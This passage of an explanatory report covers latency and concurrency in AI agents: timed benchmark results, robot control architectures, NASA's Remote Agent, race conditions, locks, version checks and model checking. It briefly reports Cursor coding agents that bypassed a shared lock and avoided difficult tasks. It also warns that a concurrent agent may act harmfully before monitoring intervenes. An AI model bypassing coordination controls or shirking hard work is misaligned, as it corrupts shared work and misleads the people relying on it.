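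The agent runs in the plain loop, making one tool call at a time, except that the program adds any new notifications to the prompt before each step. The agent can also call a tool that waits for a set time or until the next notification, and the simulator then skips ahead.

One group of 160 tasks tests timing. In a typical task, the agent has to ask several colleagues who will order a taxi, and order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. All these tasks fit within five minutes. A program compares each action that changes something with a correct sequence written by people. The agent can read as much as it likes, but a timed action must come no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late, and a single late action fails the whole task. An action due "immediately" after an event counts as due two seconds after it, so the agent has 27 seconds to notice the event, reason about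 it and act.

Froger and colleagues ran these tasks both normally and in an "instant" mode, in which generating text takes no simulated time. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting solved 34.4% of the tasks in instant mode and 0.0% with normal generation times. Claude 4 Sonnet solved fewer in instant mode (26.7%) but still solved 8.1% with normal generation times.

GPT-5's reasoning settings show the trade-off within a single model. The middle column gives its scores on Gaia2's "Execution" tasks, which require many actions in the right order but no exact timing.

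| GPT-5 reasoning setting | Execution tasks | Timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o, an older model, solved only 8.3% of the Execution tasks but 5.8% of the timed ones, more than GPT-5 at any of these settings. Froger and colleagues conclude that agents should think briefly by default and reason at length only where necessary, much as the gate does in Tetris. (The next section covers architectures that run fast and slow processes side by side.)

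These models are from 2025, and later results are scarce. In June 2026, the newest entry on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, where scores are self-reported, was from 30 September 2025. The best score on timed tasks was 8.5%, by Claude 4 Sonnet in its thinking mode. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) reran 25 of the timed tasks with a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but did so to confirm that its own simulator reproduces Gaia2's behaviour, not to compare models. GPT-5's score of zero shows how much latency can lower a score, but it is not evidence of how current models would perform.

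### Would faster inference remove the problem?

Gaia2's instant mode shows the most that faster inference (running a trained model to produce output) could achieve with the models tested. Faster inference would help GPT-5 at the high setting considerably, but the model would still fail about two thirds of the timed tasks. Froger and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difficulty to weaknesses in the models, such as poor planning over time. Some tasks also require several actions within a short period, which is hard for a loop that makes one call at a time.

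In tests, a loop that can issue several calls at once saved time but did not reliably raise scores. GPT-5 at the low setting finished its timed tasks 207 seconds sooner on average, yet its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose slightly, from 8.1% to 9.5%. Saving time helps with these tasks only if it lets the agent take the right action within the 30-second window.

Inference is also only one part of the total latency. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical systems, points out that speeding up one stage can expose a bottleneck in another. In *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026), language models answered questions about crash data by querying a database. The faster models typically took 3 to 4 seconds and the database took 4 to 5, so even a model that responded instantly would have cut the combined time by less than half.

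The same experiment shows why average speed is a poor guide for an agent with a deadline. Two reasoning models took a median of 11.3 and 56.2 seconds, without being more accurate. But on the slowest 5% of questions, the model with the 11.3-second median needed about 475 seconds or more for the whole process, compared with about 110 for the other. *Physical AI* therefore recommends measuring how often responses miss their deadlines and how old the observations behind them are, as well as how long responses take.

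Slower models are not always better, so a designer can sometimes gain speed without losing quality. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) compared models on judging whether a rewritten program still behaves as before. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, took a median of 7.5 seconds, compared with 83 seconds for Qwen 3.6 35B.

In the worked example, a model that reasons ten times as fast would need only 0.8 seconds, and the expected value would rise from 0.58 to 0.91. But the value depends only on b/a, which compares how fast the agent thinks with how fast its decisions go out of date. If both speed up tenfold, the value stays at 0.58. This could happen where agents act on the same things. If the shop installs a faster model in both of its agents, the refund agent decides sooner, but the returns agent can also change the order sooner, and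 the bank would still take hours to move the money.

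## How are agents built to sense, plan and act at the same time?

Thinking longer is less of a drawback for an agent that can keep sensing and acting while it thinks. Robot designers began building such agents in the 1980s because sense-plan-act, then the dominant design, had failed outside orderly settings.

In a sense-plan-act robot, a sensing component turns raw readings into a model of the world. A planner uses this model and a goal to work out a series of steps, and an execution component carries them out. Gat explains in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) that information flows only from sensing to planning to execution, and that executing the plan is much like running a computer program.

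Suppose such a robot plans to drive five metres along a corridor and turn left through a door. If somebody shuts the door while the robot is planning, the plan is out of date before it starts. A faster planner would help with this, but not if the wheels slip and the robot covers only four metres. It then turns into the wall, because no step in the plan checks where it is. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome", in which somebody has to chase the robot and press its emergency stop.

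### Subsumption: control without a plan

The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed an alternative, the subsumption architecture, in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986). It builds a robot's control system from layers that all run at once. Brooks lists eight levels of competence for these layers. The lowest level has the robot avoid contact with objects, the next has it wander, and higher levels have it explore, build maps and eventually make plans to change the world.

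Each layer is a network of simple programs joined by "wires" that carry values such as a speed or a heading. A higher layer influences a lower one by replacing the value on one of the lower layer's wires. For example, a wandering layer might replace the heading sent to the steering. The collision-avoidance layer keeps running underneath, so the robot can avoid a chair without help from the higher layers. In 1985 Brooks had shown the system only in a detailed simulation, but by the 1986 paper it was controlling a real robot.

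A subsumption robot stores no plan that could become outdated. Subsumption robots moved around laboratories quickly while sense-plan-act robots were still working out what to do. The most ambitious of them, Herbert, searched offices for soda cans, but according to Gat, there is no record that it ever retrieved one without a mistake.

Gat, who had designed a competing architecture, cites Hartley's (1991) engineering critique that the higher layers interfere with the internal workings of the lower ones, so a small change to a lower layer can force a redesign of the whole controller. A fixed priority order is also sometimes wrong, because a lower layer may need to overrule a higher one.

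A robot without memory also depends on its sensors at every moment. A smooth wall can reflect a sonar pulse away from the robot, so the space ahead seems open. A robot that remembered detecting the wall a second earlier could conclude that it was probably still there.

### Three layers, sorted by what they remember

Around 1990, at least three groups arrived more or less independently at a compromise. It combines a fast controller, a slow planner (or "deliberator") and a sequencer between them, all running as separate processes. In Gat's account, what distinguishes the layers is the kind of information they may store:

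| Layer | What it may rely on | How long it may take | What it does about failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Current readings, and memory that soon expires | A short, fixed maximum per cycle | Detects the failure, so that the layers above can respond |
| Sequencer | A record of what has happened so far | Little time compared with how fast the situation changes | Switches to another behaviour or consults the deliberator |
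| Deliberator | Predictions about the future | No fixed limit | Searches for a new plan |

The controller contains behaviours such as following a wall or moving through a doorway. Any information it stores has to expire, so that a false belief can mislead the robot only for a limited time. The sequencer chooses which behaviour runs and with what settings. It normally doesn't search or predict, because the answer would come too late. The deliberator can take so long that the robot changes its behaviour several times before the result arrives.

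Gat accepts that the controller's programs will sometimes fail, but they should detect when they do. Gat calls this failing "cognizantly". For example, a wall-following program should detect when it has lost the wall instead of continuing as if it were still following it. The sequencer can recover only from failures that the controller detects.

Gat's robot Alfred, which competed in a 1993 contest, shows how the layers divided the work. Its controller slowed the robot at any sign of an obstacle and sped it up only after several clear readings in a row, so a missed echo did little harm. While following a wall, the controller ignored readings much longer than the last known distance, and it stopped the robot after two metres without a valid reading. When an obstacle was straight ahead, the controller had no basis for choosing left or right, so it left the choice to the sequencer.

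In one event, Alfred had to deliver coffee in a maze without knowing its starting position. The sequencer followed the walls and recorded each turn, and the deliberator compared this record with a map until only one position fitted. Alfred was the only robot to finish, although somebody had to tell it when the coffeepot was nearby because it had no sensor for that. The deliberator used only exhaustive search, and one person wrote all the contest code in three days.

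### The Remote Agent

NASA's Remote Agent applied a similar division to a spacecraft. Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998), in *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, describe the design as it stood shortly before the launch of the probe Deep Space 1. The software has three main components and sends its commands to conventional real-time control programs, which do the work of Gat's controller:

- A planner and scheduler decides what each part of the spacecraft should do and when. An associated mission manager picks the goals for the next stretch, typically two weeks, from a list loaded at launch.
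- An executive breaks the plan down into commands. It is multi-threaded, meaning that it manages several activities at once.
- A diagnosis component, Livingstone, infers which state the hardware is in and finds ways to restore lost functions (a later section covers how it does so).

The planner could take up to eight hours to plan one week. The ion engine might have to run for more than 92% of the available time, which leaves about 13 hours a week for everything that requires it to be off. Stopping the engine to plan would have used more than half of those hours. The executive therefore keeps carrying out the old plan while the planner prepares the next one. It gives the planner its prediction of the spacecraft's state at the end of the old plan. Planning for the state in which a decision will take effect is also the remedy given earlier in this report for delays of fractions of a second.

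A plan made a week ahead cannot be exact, so the planner leaves some choices open. It may give a range of start times for an activity, and the executive picks one as events unfold. Nobody can predict exactly how long the ion engine will take to start, so the planner schedules more periods of thrust than the spacecraft may need. The executive measures how much thrust has built up and skips any periods it doesn't need.

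If an activity fails, the executive tries another method or requests a repair from Livingstone. If neither works, it abandons the plan, puts the spacecraft into a stable standby mode and requests a new plan that starts from that state. This fallback can make the spacecraft miss an opportunity. If the plan failed during a comet encounter, for example, the comet would be out of sight before a new plan was ready.

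The Remote Agent departs from Gat's rules by letting Livingstone search for explanations and repairs inside the fast part of the loop, where Gat would normally allow no search. Muscettola and colleagues argue that spacecraft can fail in too many combinations for engineers to prepare every response in advance, and that a carefully restricted search can be fast enough. A computation can therefore run in the fast part of the loop if it finishes in time, even if it involves search.

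NASA ran the software on Deep Space 1, some 96 million kilometres from Earth, for two days from 17 May 1999. A deadlock, explained in the next section, interrupted that run, and NASA ran the software again on 21 May. JPL, the NASA laboratory involved, declared the experiment a success in *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). The runs show that the components could control a real spacecraft together, but they were too short to test the months of unattended operation that the engineers had designed the software for.

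### The same choices in language-model agents

The plain language-model loop resembles sense-plan-act with very short plans. The model sees the result of each step, but it receives no new input while generating text. Designers have since added several forms of concurrency, which Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) review in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*.

The smallest change is to add an event queue, as in the Gaia2 tests. The queue stores messages, alerts and tool results until the model finishes what it is generating and can read them. An interrupt reaches the model sooner by pausing or redirecting work in progress. Voice assistants use interrupts when the user starts to speak over them, and some coding assistants let the user correct a request while the model is working on it.

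**Non-blocking tool calls.** After making a non-blocking call, the agent keeps working, and the result arrives later as a new event. Suppose the refund agent needs 20 seconds to find out from the bank whether the customer has disputed the charge, and 30 seconds to draft a reply to her. The plain loop does one task after the other, which takes 50 seconds. If the agent drafts the reply while it waits for the bank's answer, both tasks take 30 seconds in total.

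But the agent has to keep track of which calls are pending and which of its next steps depend on them. It can draft the reply before the bank answers, but it should not issue the refund until then. If there turns out to be a dispute, it may have to discard the draft.

An agent can also delegate part of a task to subagents, which are other model instances with their own instructions. This saves time only if several subagents work at once or the main agent keeps working while they run. An agent that starts one subagent and waits for its answer is still running a sequential loop.

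### RRARA: a fast reflex with slower reflection

In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) combined a fast layer and a language model in an agent called RRARA. They tested it in HAZARD, a simulator in which an agent rescues objects from fire, flood or wind. Each object is worth one or five points. Damage halves its value and destruction reduces it to zero. The score is the share of the total value that the agent saves.

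The simulator normally pauses while the agent thinks. Zheng and colleagues instead advanced it 30 frames for every second of thinking, while the agent stood still. GPT-5 took an average of four seconds per decision, or 120 frames, and a fire lasted at most 1,500 frames. In the fire scenes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score when the simulator paused (0.77), but its score fell to 0.10 when the simulator kept running. A simple rule-based agent went from 0.33 to 0.35.

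RRARA always has an action ready. Depending on the version, the agent picks its next target object by fixed rules or works through an ordered list that a language model wrote in advance. While the agent moves, a second language-model process, the reflector, uses the latest observations to judge whether the current action still makes sense. The agent continues unless the reflector rejects that action and names a better target.

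The version with a prepared list also computes how outdated the list has become:

staleness = λ_T S_T + λ_A S_A + λ_O S_O + λ_H S_H

The four S terms measure how much time has passed, how far the agent has moved, how many objects have changed and how much the hazard has spread. The λ factors set their weights. Changes to valuable objects count for more. When the total reaches 0.6, the agent discards the list and requests a new one.

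These are the average scores over the three hazards with the clock running:

| Agent | Waiting time per decision | Share of value saved |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.00 s | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.54 s | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 4.00 s | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.83 s | 0.11 |
| Fixed rules with reflector | 0.00 s | 0.37 |
| Prepared list without reflector | 0.40 s | 0.40 |
| Prepared list with reflector | 0.38 s | 0.44 |

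Zheng and colleagues compare RRARA's 0.44 with the 0.25 of the best ordinary language-model agent. But RRARA's reflector was GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on examples from GPT-5, and the same kind of training raised GPT-3.5 to 0.35 without any reflex layer. The architecture adds 0.09 to that, and the version with fixed rules adds only 0.02.

The reflector helped most where the fast layer was weakest. It almost doubled the score of the fixed rules but added only 0.04 to the score of the prepared list, which is not strong evidence of an improvement with 25 test scenes per hazard. The prepared list alone scored higher than the fixed rules with a reflector. Most of the benefit seems to come from planning several steps at once, so that the agent rarely has to wait for a model.

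The test also favours RRARA somewhat. The ordinary agents had to stand still while they thought, although a real robot could continue its previous action. The waiting times exclude the reflector's own computation, which runs in the background but still needs hardware. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge both points and have not tried RRARA on a physical robot.

### AsyncLLM: several activities within one model

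Whereas RRARA joins separate components, Yakushev and colleagues' AsyncLLM lets one language model carry on several activities at once. A developer defines each activity as a coroutine, a piece of a program that can pause while others run. One coroutine might reason about a problem while another explains the progress to the user.

Each coroutine writes to its own block of the model's working memory, the internal record of the text the model has processed. The developer decides which blocks each coroutine can read. The explaining coroutine can therefore use the other coroutine's reasoning as it is written, without processing it again as new text. The model needs no further training for this.

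The coroutines share the hardware, and the system gives each one a portion of every processing step so that processing a long document in one does not delay a quick reaction in another. On one graphics processor, the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B generated 96 tokens per second with one coroutine and a total of 284 with four, so each of the four ran at about three quarters of the speed of one running alone.

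Yakushev and colleagues first checked whether a model can use a correction that arrives while it is reasoning. They gave it a problem with an altered image and later replaced the image with the right one. The model could change course, but it was less accurate the later the correction came, partly because it had sometimes already answered. A correction also does not help with an action the agent has already taken.

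In two scenarios from the video game Doom, one coroutine planned and a faster one turned the plan into moves. This agent reacted much faster than a sequential one built on the same model and kept the benefit of reasoning. When the model wrote its own coroutines, the results were good at first in the scenario where the player collects health packs, but worse in a corridor full of enemies.

The clearest comparison uses 34 tasks in which an agent reads a running computer system's logs to detect a fault, such as a program that uses more and more memory. A sequential agent read the whole log before answering. A second agent could answer after reading any part, and a third could also skip parts that looked unimportant. The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A forward pass is one run of the model's network, which can produce a token for each of several coroutines at once.

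| Agent | Tasks solved (of 34) | Average share of the log before answering | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, reads everything | 21 | 100% | 8,452 |
| Sequential, can answer early | 16 | 59% | 6,641 |
| Sequential, can also skip parts | 9 | 66% | 3,686 |
| AsyncLLM | 19 | 55% | 3,837 |

AsyncLLM answered after reading little more than half the log and needed fewer than half as many passes as the agent that waited, but it solved two fewer tasks. With a smaller model, AsyncLLM solved 14 tasks, the agent that waited solved 16, and a sequential agent that could answer early solved 15. These differences are too small to show that concurrency itself reduces accuracy. An earlier answer could well be worth a small loss of accuracy when a fault is getting worse by the minute, but it would not help an investigation after the event.

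Even with concurrency, the model reasoned at length about irrelevant details, fell behind the log and scored below 10% until the researchers added instructions to consider only resource problems and keep its reasoning short.

### Speed, coherence and verification

All the concurrent designs respond faster to a change, but only when the fast part can produce the response by itself. Alfred's controller could always stop, which is nearly always safe for a small robot. The refund agent's fast layer could put a refund on hold when a dispute arrives, but it has no comparably safe fast response for paying. A layer that issued refunds without waiting for the slower reasoning would be worse than a slow agent. Yakushev and colleagues themselves warn that a concurrent agent may carry out a harmful action before its slower reasoning or monitoring can intervene.

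Fast reactions can also make a plan less coherent. A subsumption robot has no plan, unlike a sense-plan-act robot, and may respond sensibly to every situation without finishing its task. An agent that reconsiders too often has a similar problem. In one of the fire scenes, GPT-5 kept changing its target and lost time going back and forth. RRARA limits this by continuing its current action by default, and the Remote Agent limits it by letting the executive choose only within the ranges the plan allows. Too much commitment can also cause problems. In the same scene, the agent with a prepared list and no reflector ignored a nearby object.

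Concurrency is hardest to justify when somebody has to verify the system. Two concurrent activities of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a fault may appear in only a few of them. Layers make verification easier where engineers can test one alone, as they can with a controller that has a fixed time limit and little memory. The sequencer is harder to verify. Gat concedes that ESL, the flexible language used in the Remote Agent's executive, is more difficult to analyse than more restricted languages. In *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy*, Smith, Millar and colleagues (1999) made a credible verification strategy one of the experiment's objectives.

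When two coroutines in AsyncLLM write while reading each other's memory, the result does not correspond to any single sequence of text the model could have processed. To reproduce a fault, an engineer would therefore need a record of what each coroutine had written at every step, not just the finished text.

### When a sequential loop is enough

Gat's argument for three layers depends on how fast the environment changes compared with the planner. Gat notes that if the planner is fast enough or the world slow enough, the controller could contain the planner, and the result would be sense-plan-act again. In 1998 Gat thought realistic robot environments could not meet this condition, but much office and programming work meets it fairly well.

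A sequential loop has advantages in such settings. Each decision can use all earlier results, and the log shows what information the agent had when it acted. Extra speed may also bring no benefit, as in the Gaia2 tests when GPT-5 could issue several calls at once. A designer can often get most of the available speed by running only independent lookups in parallel and having the agent wait for all the results before it decides anything.

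For the refund agent, this would mean requesting the order record, refund history and dispute status at the same time, then deciding, then rereading the record just before paying. Reactive layers would add little, because nothing at a refund desk requires an answer within a second. But a sequential loop orders only the refund agent's own steps, so the returns agent can still issue its refund after the refund agent rereads the record but before it pays.

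## What goes wrong when concurrent activities share the same state?

Rereading the record just before paying makes a double refund less likely, but it can still happen. Suppose that the refund agent and the returns agent both handle the $500 order. Each of them reads the record, then pays if the record shows no refund:

| Step | Refund agent | Returns agent | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads "not refunded" | | $0 |
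| 2 | | Reads "not refunded" | $0 |
| 3 | Pays $500 | | $500 |
| 4 | | Pays $500 | $1,000 |

If the returns agent had read the record after step 3, it would have seen the refund and stopped. The fault is a race condition, meaning that the result depends on the order in which concurrent steps occur. The four steps can interleave in six orders. In two of them, one agent finishes before the other starts, and the shop pays $500. In the other four, both agents read before either pays, and the shop pays $1,000.

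The longer the gap between reading and paying, the more often the bad orders occur. If each agent takes 30 seconds and picks up the order at a random moment in an eight-hour day, they overlap in about one case in 480. With a gap of 30 milliseconds, they would overlap in about one in 480,000. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that races are a particular problem for language-model agents because they may reason for seconds or minutes between tool calls that take milliseconds.

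### Lost updates and stale reads

Races can also corrupt a record even when every payment is correct. Suppose the customer is owed $100 for damage and $20 for postage, and the order record shows the total refunded so far. Both agents read a total of $0. The refund agent pays $100 and writes "$100", then the returns agent pays $20 and writes "$20". The record now shows $20, although the customer has received $120. This is called a lost update: one write silently overwrites another because both were based on the same earlier reading. Yang and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that load the same file and change different functions in it, so that whichever agent saves last erases the other's work.

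An agent can also do damage without overwriting anything. In another example from the same source, a coding agent reads a file and starts writing a program that uses one of its functions, while a second agent renames that function. The finished program then refers to a name that no longer exists, even though each agent did its own task correctly.

Database designers count the outcome of concurrent activities as correct if it is serializable, meaning the activities could also have produced it by running one after another in some order. The double refund fails this test because, if the agents had run one after another, the second would have seen the first one's refund and stopped.

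*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a less obvious failure on a running computer cluster. A repair agent had to find every service running a faulty version of some software and restore the right version, while another agent had to set up a trial copy of one of these services. The repair agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the other agent copied its service before the repair. Both reported success, but the cluster now contained a faulty copy that would receive users at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the right version. The agents never wrote to the same object, so giving each agent its own objects to change would not have prevented the fault.

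### Repairing the refund with a lock

A lock allows only one activity at a time to use something. To prevent the double refund, each agent follows the same procedure:

1. Acquire the lock on the order, waiting if another agent holds it.
2. Read the record.
3. If it shows no refund, pay and record the refund.
4. Release the lock.

If the refund agent acquires the lock first, the returns agent waits, then reads "refunded" and pays nothing. The steps an agent carries out while holding the lock form a critical section. This section has to include reading the record as well as paying, since an agent that read the record before acquiring the lock could still act on old information. The agent can do its 30 seconds of reasoning before acquiring the lock, then hold the lock only to reread the record and pay, which might take a second.

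The main drawback of a lock is that other activities must wait for it. A lock also works only if everybody uses it, and the customer's bank will not acquire the shop's lock before opening a dispute. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how coding agents at the software company Cursor claimed tasks through a shared file protected by a lock. Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and some changed the file without acquiring it. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. Cursor later reported that more prompting did not help. It is safer to have the refund tool acquire and release the lock automatically than to rely on the model to do so.

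Locks can also cause deadlock, in which each of several activities waits for a lock that another holds. Suppose a refund agent and a returns agent each need to lock both an order and the customer's account. The refund agent locks the order and waits for the account, while the returns agent has locked the account and waits for the order. Neither can continue. Designers can prevent this by requiring every agent to acquire the locks in the same sequence. A program can also detect the deadlock and make one agent release its locks and undo its work, but it cannot undo a refund that has already been paid.

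### Repairing it with a version check

The shop can also prevent the double refund without making anybody wait. It gives each record a version number that rises by one with every change. When an agent writes to the record, it includes the version number it read, and the database accepts the write only if that version is still current. The database does the comparison and the write in one indivisible step, so no other write can change the record between them.

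1. Both agents read version 7 of the record, which shows "not refunded".
2. The refund agent asks to change the status to "refund in progress" if the version is still 7. The database accepts, and the version becomes 8.
3. The returns agent makes the same request for version 7, and the database rejects it.
4. The refund agent pays. The returns agent rereads the record, sees that a refund is in progress and stops.

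The agents have to claim the refund before they pay. If they paid first and updated the record afterwards, the database would still reject one of the updates, but the shop would already have paid $1,000. The drawback of claiming first is that if the refund agent crashes after step 2, the record shows "refund in progress" and somebody has to find out whether the money was sent (a later section covers this problem).

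With a version check, an agent whose write fails loses its work and has to start again from the new record. This wastes little work when conflicts are rare. When they are frequent, an agent may have to start over several times.

Cursor replaced its locks with version checks, which Lin found simpler and more robust. The checks stopped the agents from overwriting each other's work, but the agents, all of equal status, then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. They made better progress once Cursor divided them into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out. The agents' avoidance of difficult tasks qualifies the claim by Yang and colleagues that many coordination failures are fundamentally concurrency problems, because version checks did not prevent it.

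A version check also protects only the reads it covers. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a program that sits between language-model agents and their shared data and checks versions. It uses each agent's network requests to infer what the agent has read. Lyu and colleagues point out that the program could not detect 74% of reads on a set of programming tasks. If an agent bases a decision on one of those reads, the version check cannot detect that the information has changed.

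Agents can avoid some conflicts by working on separate copies and merging them at the end. Yang and colleagues cite a coding system that scored 63.3% with separate copies and 55.5% without them, while a single agent scored 57.2%. However, Lyu and colleagues note that merging files line by line may produce code that does not compile, and that nobody can make a working copy of a live computer cluster. Nobody can make a working copy of a customer's bank account either.

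### What the repairs cost language-model agents

Lyu and colleagues compared these methods on ten pairs of tasks, half from office work and half from running computer systems. They ran each method ten times on every pair, using two agents. Without coordination, the agents were about 1.5 times as fast as when they worked one after the other, but only 13% of the runs ended correctly.

Locks made the results much more reliable but removed nearly all of the speed gain. The agents were only 1.04 times as fast as when they worked serially, and they averaged 0.81 deadlocks per run. Each agent read widely at the start of a task and kept a lock on everything it had read until the task was finished. Other agents could read a locked object but not write to it, so two agents that had read the same object could each block the other from changing it.

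Version checks did worse. An agent had to abandon its work and start again an average of 0.95 times per run. The agents took longer than when they worked serially and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

The researchers' own system, CoAgent, notifies agents of conflicts instead of blocking or restarting them. It ranks the agents at the start. When a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked one has already read, CoAgent notifies the lower-ranked agent, which decides whether the change matters and corrects only the affected part of its work. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, but it used 1.15 times as many tokens and was correct about 5% less often. In five of its 100 runs, the notified agent misjudged whether the change mattered.

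The case of the faulty trial copy shows the differences on a single pair of tasks:

| Method | Time | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Correct |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Faulty copy |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Correct |
| Version checks on everything read | 63.7 s | Correct |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct |

These figures don't measure how often agents conflict in ordinary work, because Lyu and colleagues constructed every pair to produce a conflict. They also applied locks and version checks to whole tasks, whereas the refund repairs cover a single record for about a second and so would add much less overhead.

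CoAgent would not speed up a refund. It relies on being able to undo writes that happen in the wrong order, and payments and sent emails can't be undone, so it holds such actions back until every higher-ranked agent has finished.

### The gap between checking and acting

In the double refund, each agent checks a condition and acts on it later, when it may no longer be true. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, or a check-to-use gap for short. It can happen with only one agent, since the customer's dispute with her bank can also make the refund agent's check outdated.

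Such a gap in ordinary automated software contributed to a major failure of Amazon's cloud services in October 2025. Programs called enactors apply plans that update the network addresses of Amazon's database service, DynamoDB. Before an enactor applies a plan, it checks that the plan is newer than the last one applied. According to Amazon's engineers, quoted in *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*, one enactor was so slow that its check was outdated by the time it applied its plan, and it overwrote a newer plan with a much older one. Meanwhile, another enactor had started to delete old plans, including the one now in use.

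The enactor, the program that writes DynamoDB's addresses, applied an old plan, and other programs could then no longer find DynamoDB's address. InfoQ (2025) quotes Amazon's statement that the root cause was a "latent race condition". According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, DynamoDB had higher error rates for almost three hours, and the whole event lasted more than 14 hours. The enactor would have rejected the old plan if it had compared the plans in the same step as it wrote the addresses.

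In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied check-to-use gaps in language-model agents. Their benchmark has 66 tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging, each requiring at least two tool calls. They examined the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand and found a possible gap in 56 tasks. In these tasks, an earlier call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it not having changed.

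They then tested three defences with the model GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced the number of plans with a gap from 55 to 53. The requests were quite explicit, which left little room for a different plan.
- Monitoring the agent's tool calls for risky pairs, which GPT-4o had identified in advance from the tools' descriptions. The monitor detected 25% of the risky cases in the reference sequences and 14% in the agent's own plans. The descriptions alone do not show whether a particular task depends on the earlier reading.
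- Fusing two risky calls into one tool, so that the model does not reason between them. In the Slack tasks, this shortened the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defences, the share of completed runs that contained a gap fell from 12% to 8% (from about eight runs to five), and the average gap became 95% shorter. The 12% evidently measures something different from the share of plans with a gap, which was much higher (55 of 66).

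Shortening the gap between a check and the action that depends on it reduces accidental collisions roughly in proportion, but gives less protection against someone who can deliberately time a change. Combining the two calls doesn't close the gap completely if the outside service handles them as separate requests. A version check closes it because the service that stores the record compares the versions itself. Approvals have the same problem when circumstances change after a person approves an action but before the agent carries it out, as a later section explains.

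### The Remote Agent's deadlock

The deadlock that interrupted the Remote Agent's flight in May 1999 began with a gap of a fraction of a second between checking a value and acting on it, as Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. One of the executive's concurrent tasks, task A, had to respond to a particular event. Each occurrence of the event raised a counter by one, and task A stored the last value it had read. If the counter had changed since then, task A did its work and signalled an event to another task, B; otherwise it slept until the next event. Task B in turn produced the events that task A was waiting for.

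The fault required the following sequence:

1. Task A checks the counter, sees no new event and decides to sleep.
2. Before A is asleep, task B signals a new event. The counter rises, but no task is waiting for the signal yet.
3. Task A goes to sleep and misses the event.
4. Task B waits for a signal from A, which A will send only after another event wakes it.

Each task was now waiting for the other. This deadlock came from a missing lock, rather than from two locks as the refund agents' deadlock did. If the programmers had put the check and the start of the wait into one critical section, task B could not have signalled between the two.

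About 20 hours into the run, the engineers noticed that the software had not executed a command as expected. By then the experiment had met 70% of its objectives. They found the fault the same day, and a six-hour run on 21 May met the remaining 30%. The engineers had prepared a correction, but the mission team decided not to send it because it had undergone too little testing and the fault was very unlikely to recur.

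The error had not appeared in more than 300 hours of testing on the ground. Testers can choose the commands and the simulated faults, but they usually do not control exactly when each task runs, which depends on the computer, the operating system and whatever else is running. The testing did uncover 100 to 200 bugs in 18 months, mostly on simple simulators. The most realistic test systems were scarce and ran no faster than real time, so the engineers used them only for normal scenarios and some tests of timing and performance.

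### Checking every order

The 184,756 possible orders of two ten-step processes, mentioned earlier, are the 20! / (10! × 10!) ways of choosing which ten of the twenty positions belong to the first process. Trying a different order every second would take 51 hours. A third ten-step process raises the number to about 5.6 trillion. Ordinary testing is less efficient, because the tester does not choose the order and most runs may repeat the same few. If a faulty order occurs once in 100,000 runs, a thousand runs have a 1% chance of revealing it.

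Model checking covers all the orders by exploring states instead of individual runs. An engineer writes a simplified model of the program with a finite number of states, and a property that must hold, such as "the shop never refunds more than $500". The model checker starts from the initial state, tries every step that any process could take next, and repeats this from each state it hasn't already explored. If it finds a violation, it reports the steps that led there. For the double refund, it would report four steps like those in the table at the start of this section.

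This is feasible because many orders pass through the same states. Each of the two ten-step processes can have completed between 0 and 10 steps, which gives only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations. All 184,756 orders are different routes through them. But data adds states. If the processes share a counter, the same two positions with a different counter value are a separate state.

Havelund and colleagues used this method on part of the Remote Agent's executive in 1997, two years before the flight. They spent 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. The checker, SPIN, typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in 20 seconds or less. It found five errors, four of them classic concurrency faults, and the programmers thought testing would probably have missed them.

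One of these errors had the same form as the later failure in flight. A monitoring task checked for new events, found none and went to sleep, missing an event that arrived between the check and the sleep. Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the check and the wait into a critical section. But the code that failed in flight was in another part of the executive, which the programmers wrote after the 1997 study. Nobody ran the model checker on that code, because the study was meant to evaluate the method, not to approve the software.

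After the failure, the researchers tested whether model checking could have found the error. They knew it involved communication between a planner process and an executive process, but not where it was. Over one weekend, some of them picked out about 700 lines of suspicious code, and others built a model of it. The model checker found the deadlock that had occurred in flight. Members of both groups had recognised the pattern from 1997, so an unfamiliar error might well have taken longer to find.

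A model checker can miss errors in details that its model leaves out, and it cannot explore every state of a language model. But an engineer can check the program that surrounds the language model, and treat the language model as a process that might request any permitted tool call at any time. *S-Bus* reports an exhaustive check of 20,763,484 states for three agents, but only a reduced version for four. Such a check can cover the rules for reading and writing shared data, but not whether the agents' combined text makes sense, which *S-Bus* leaves to experiments.

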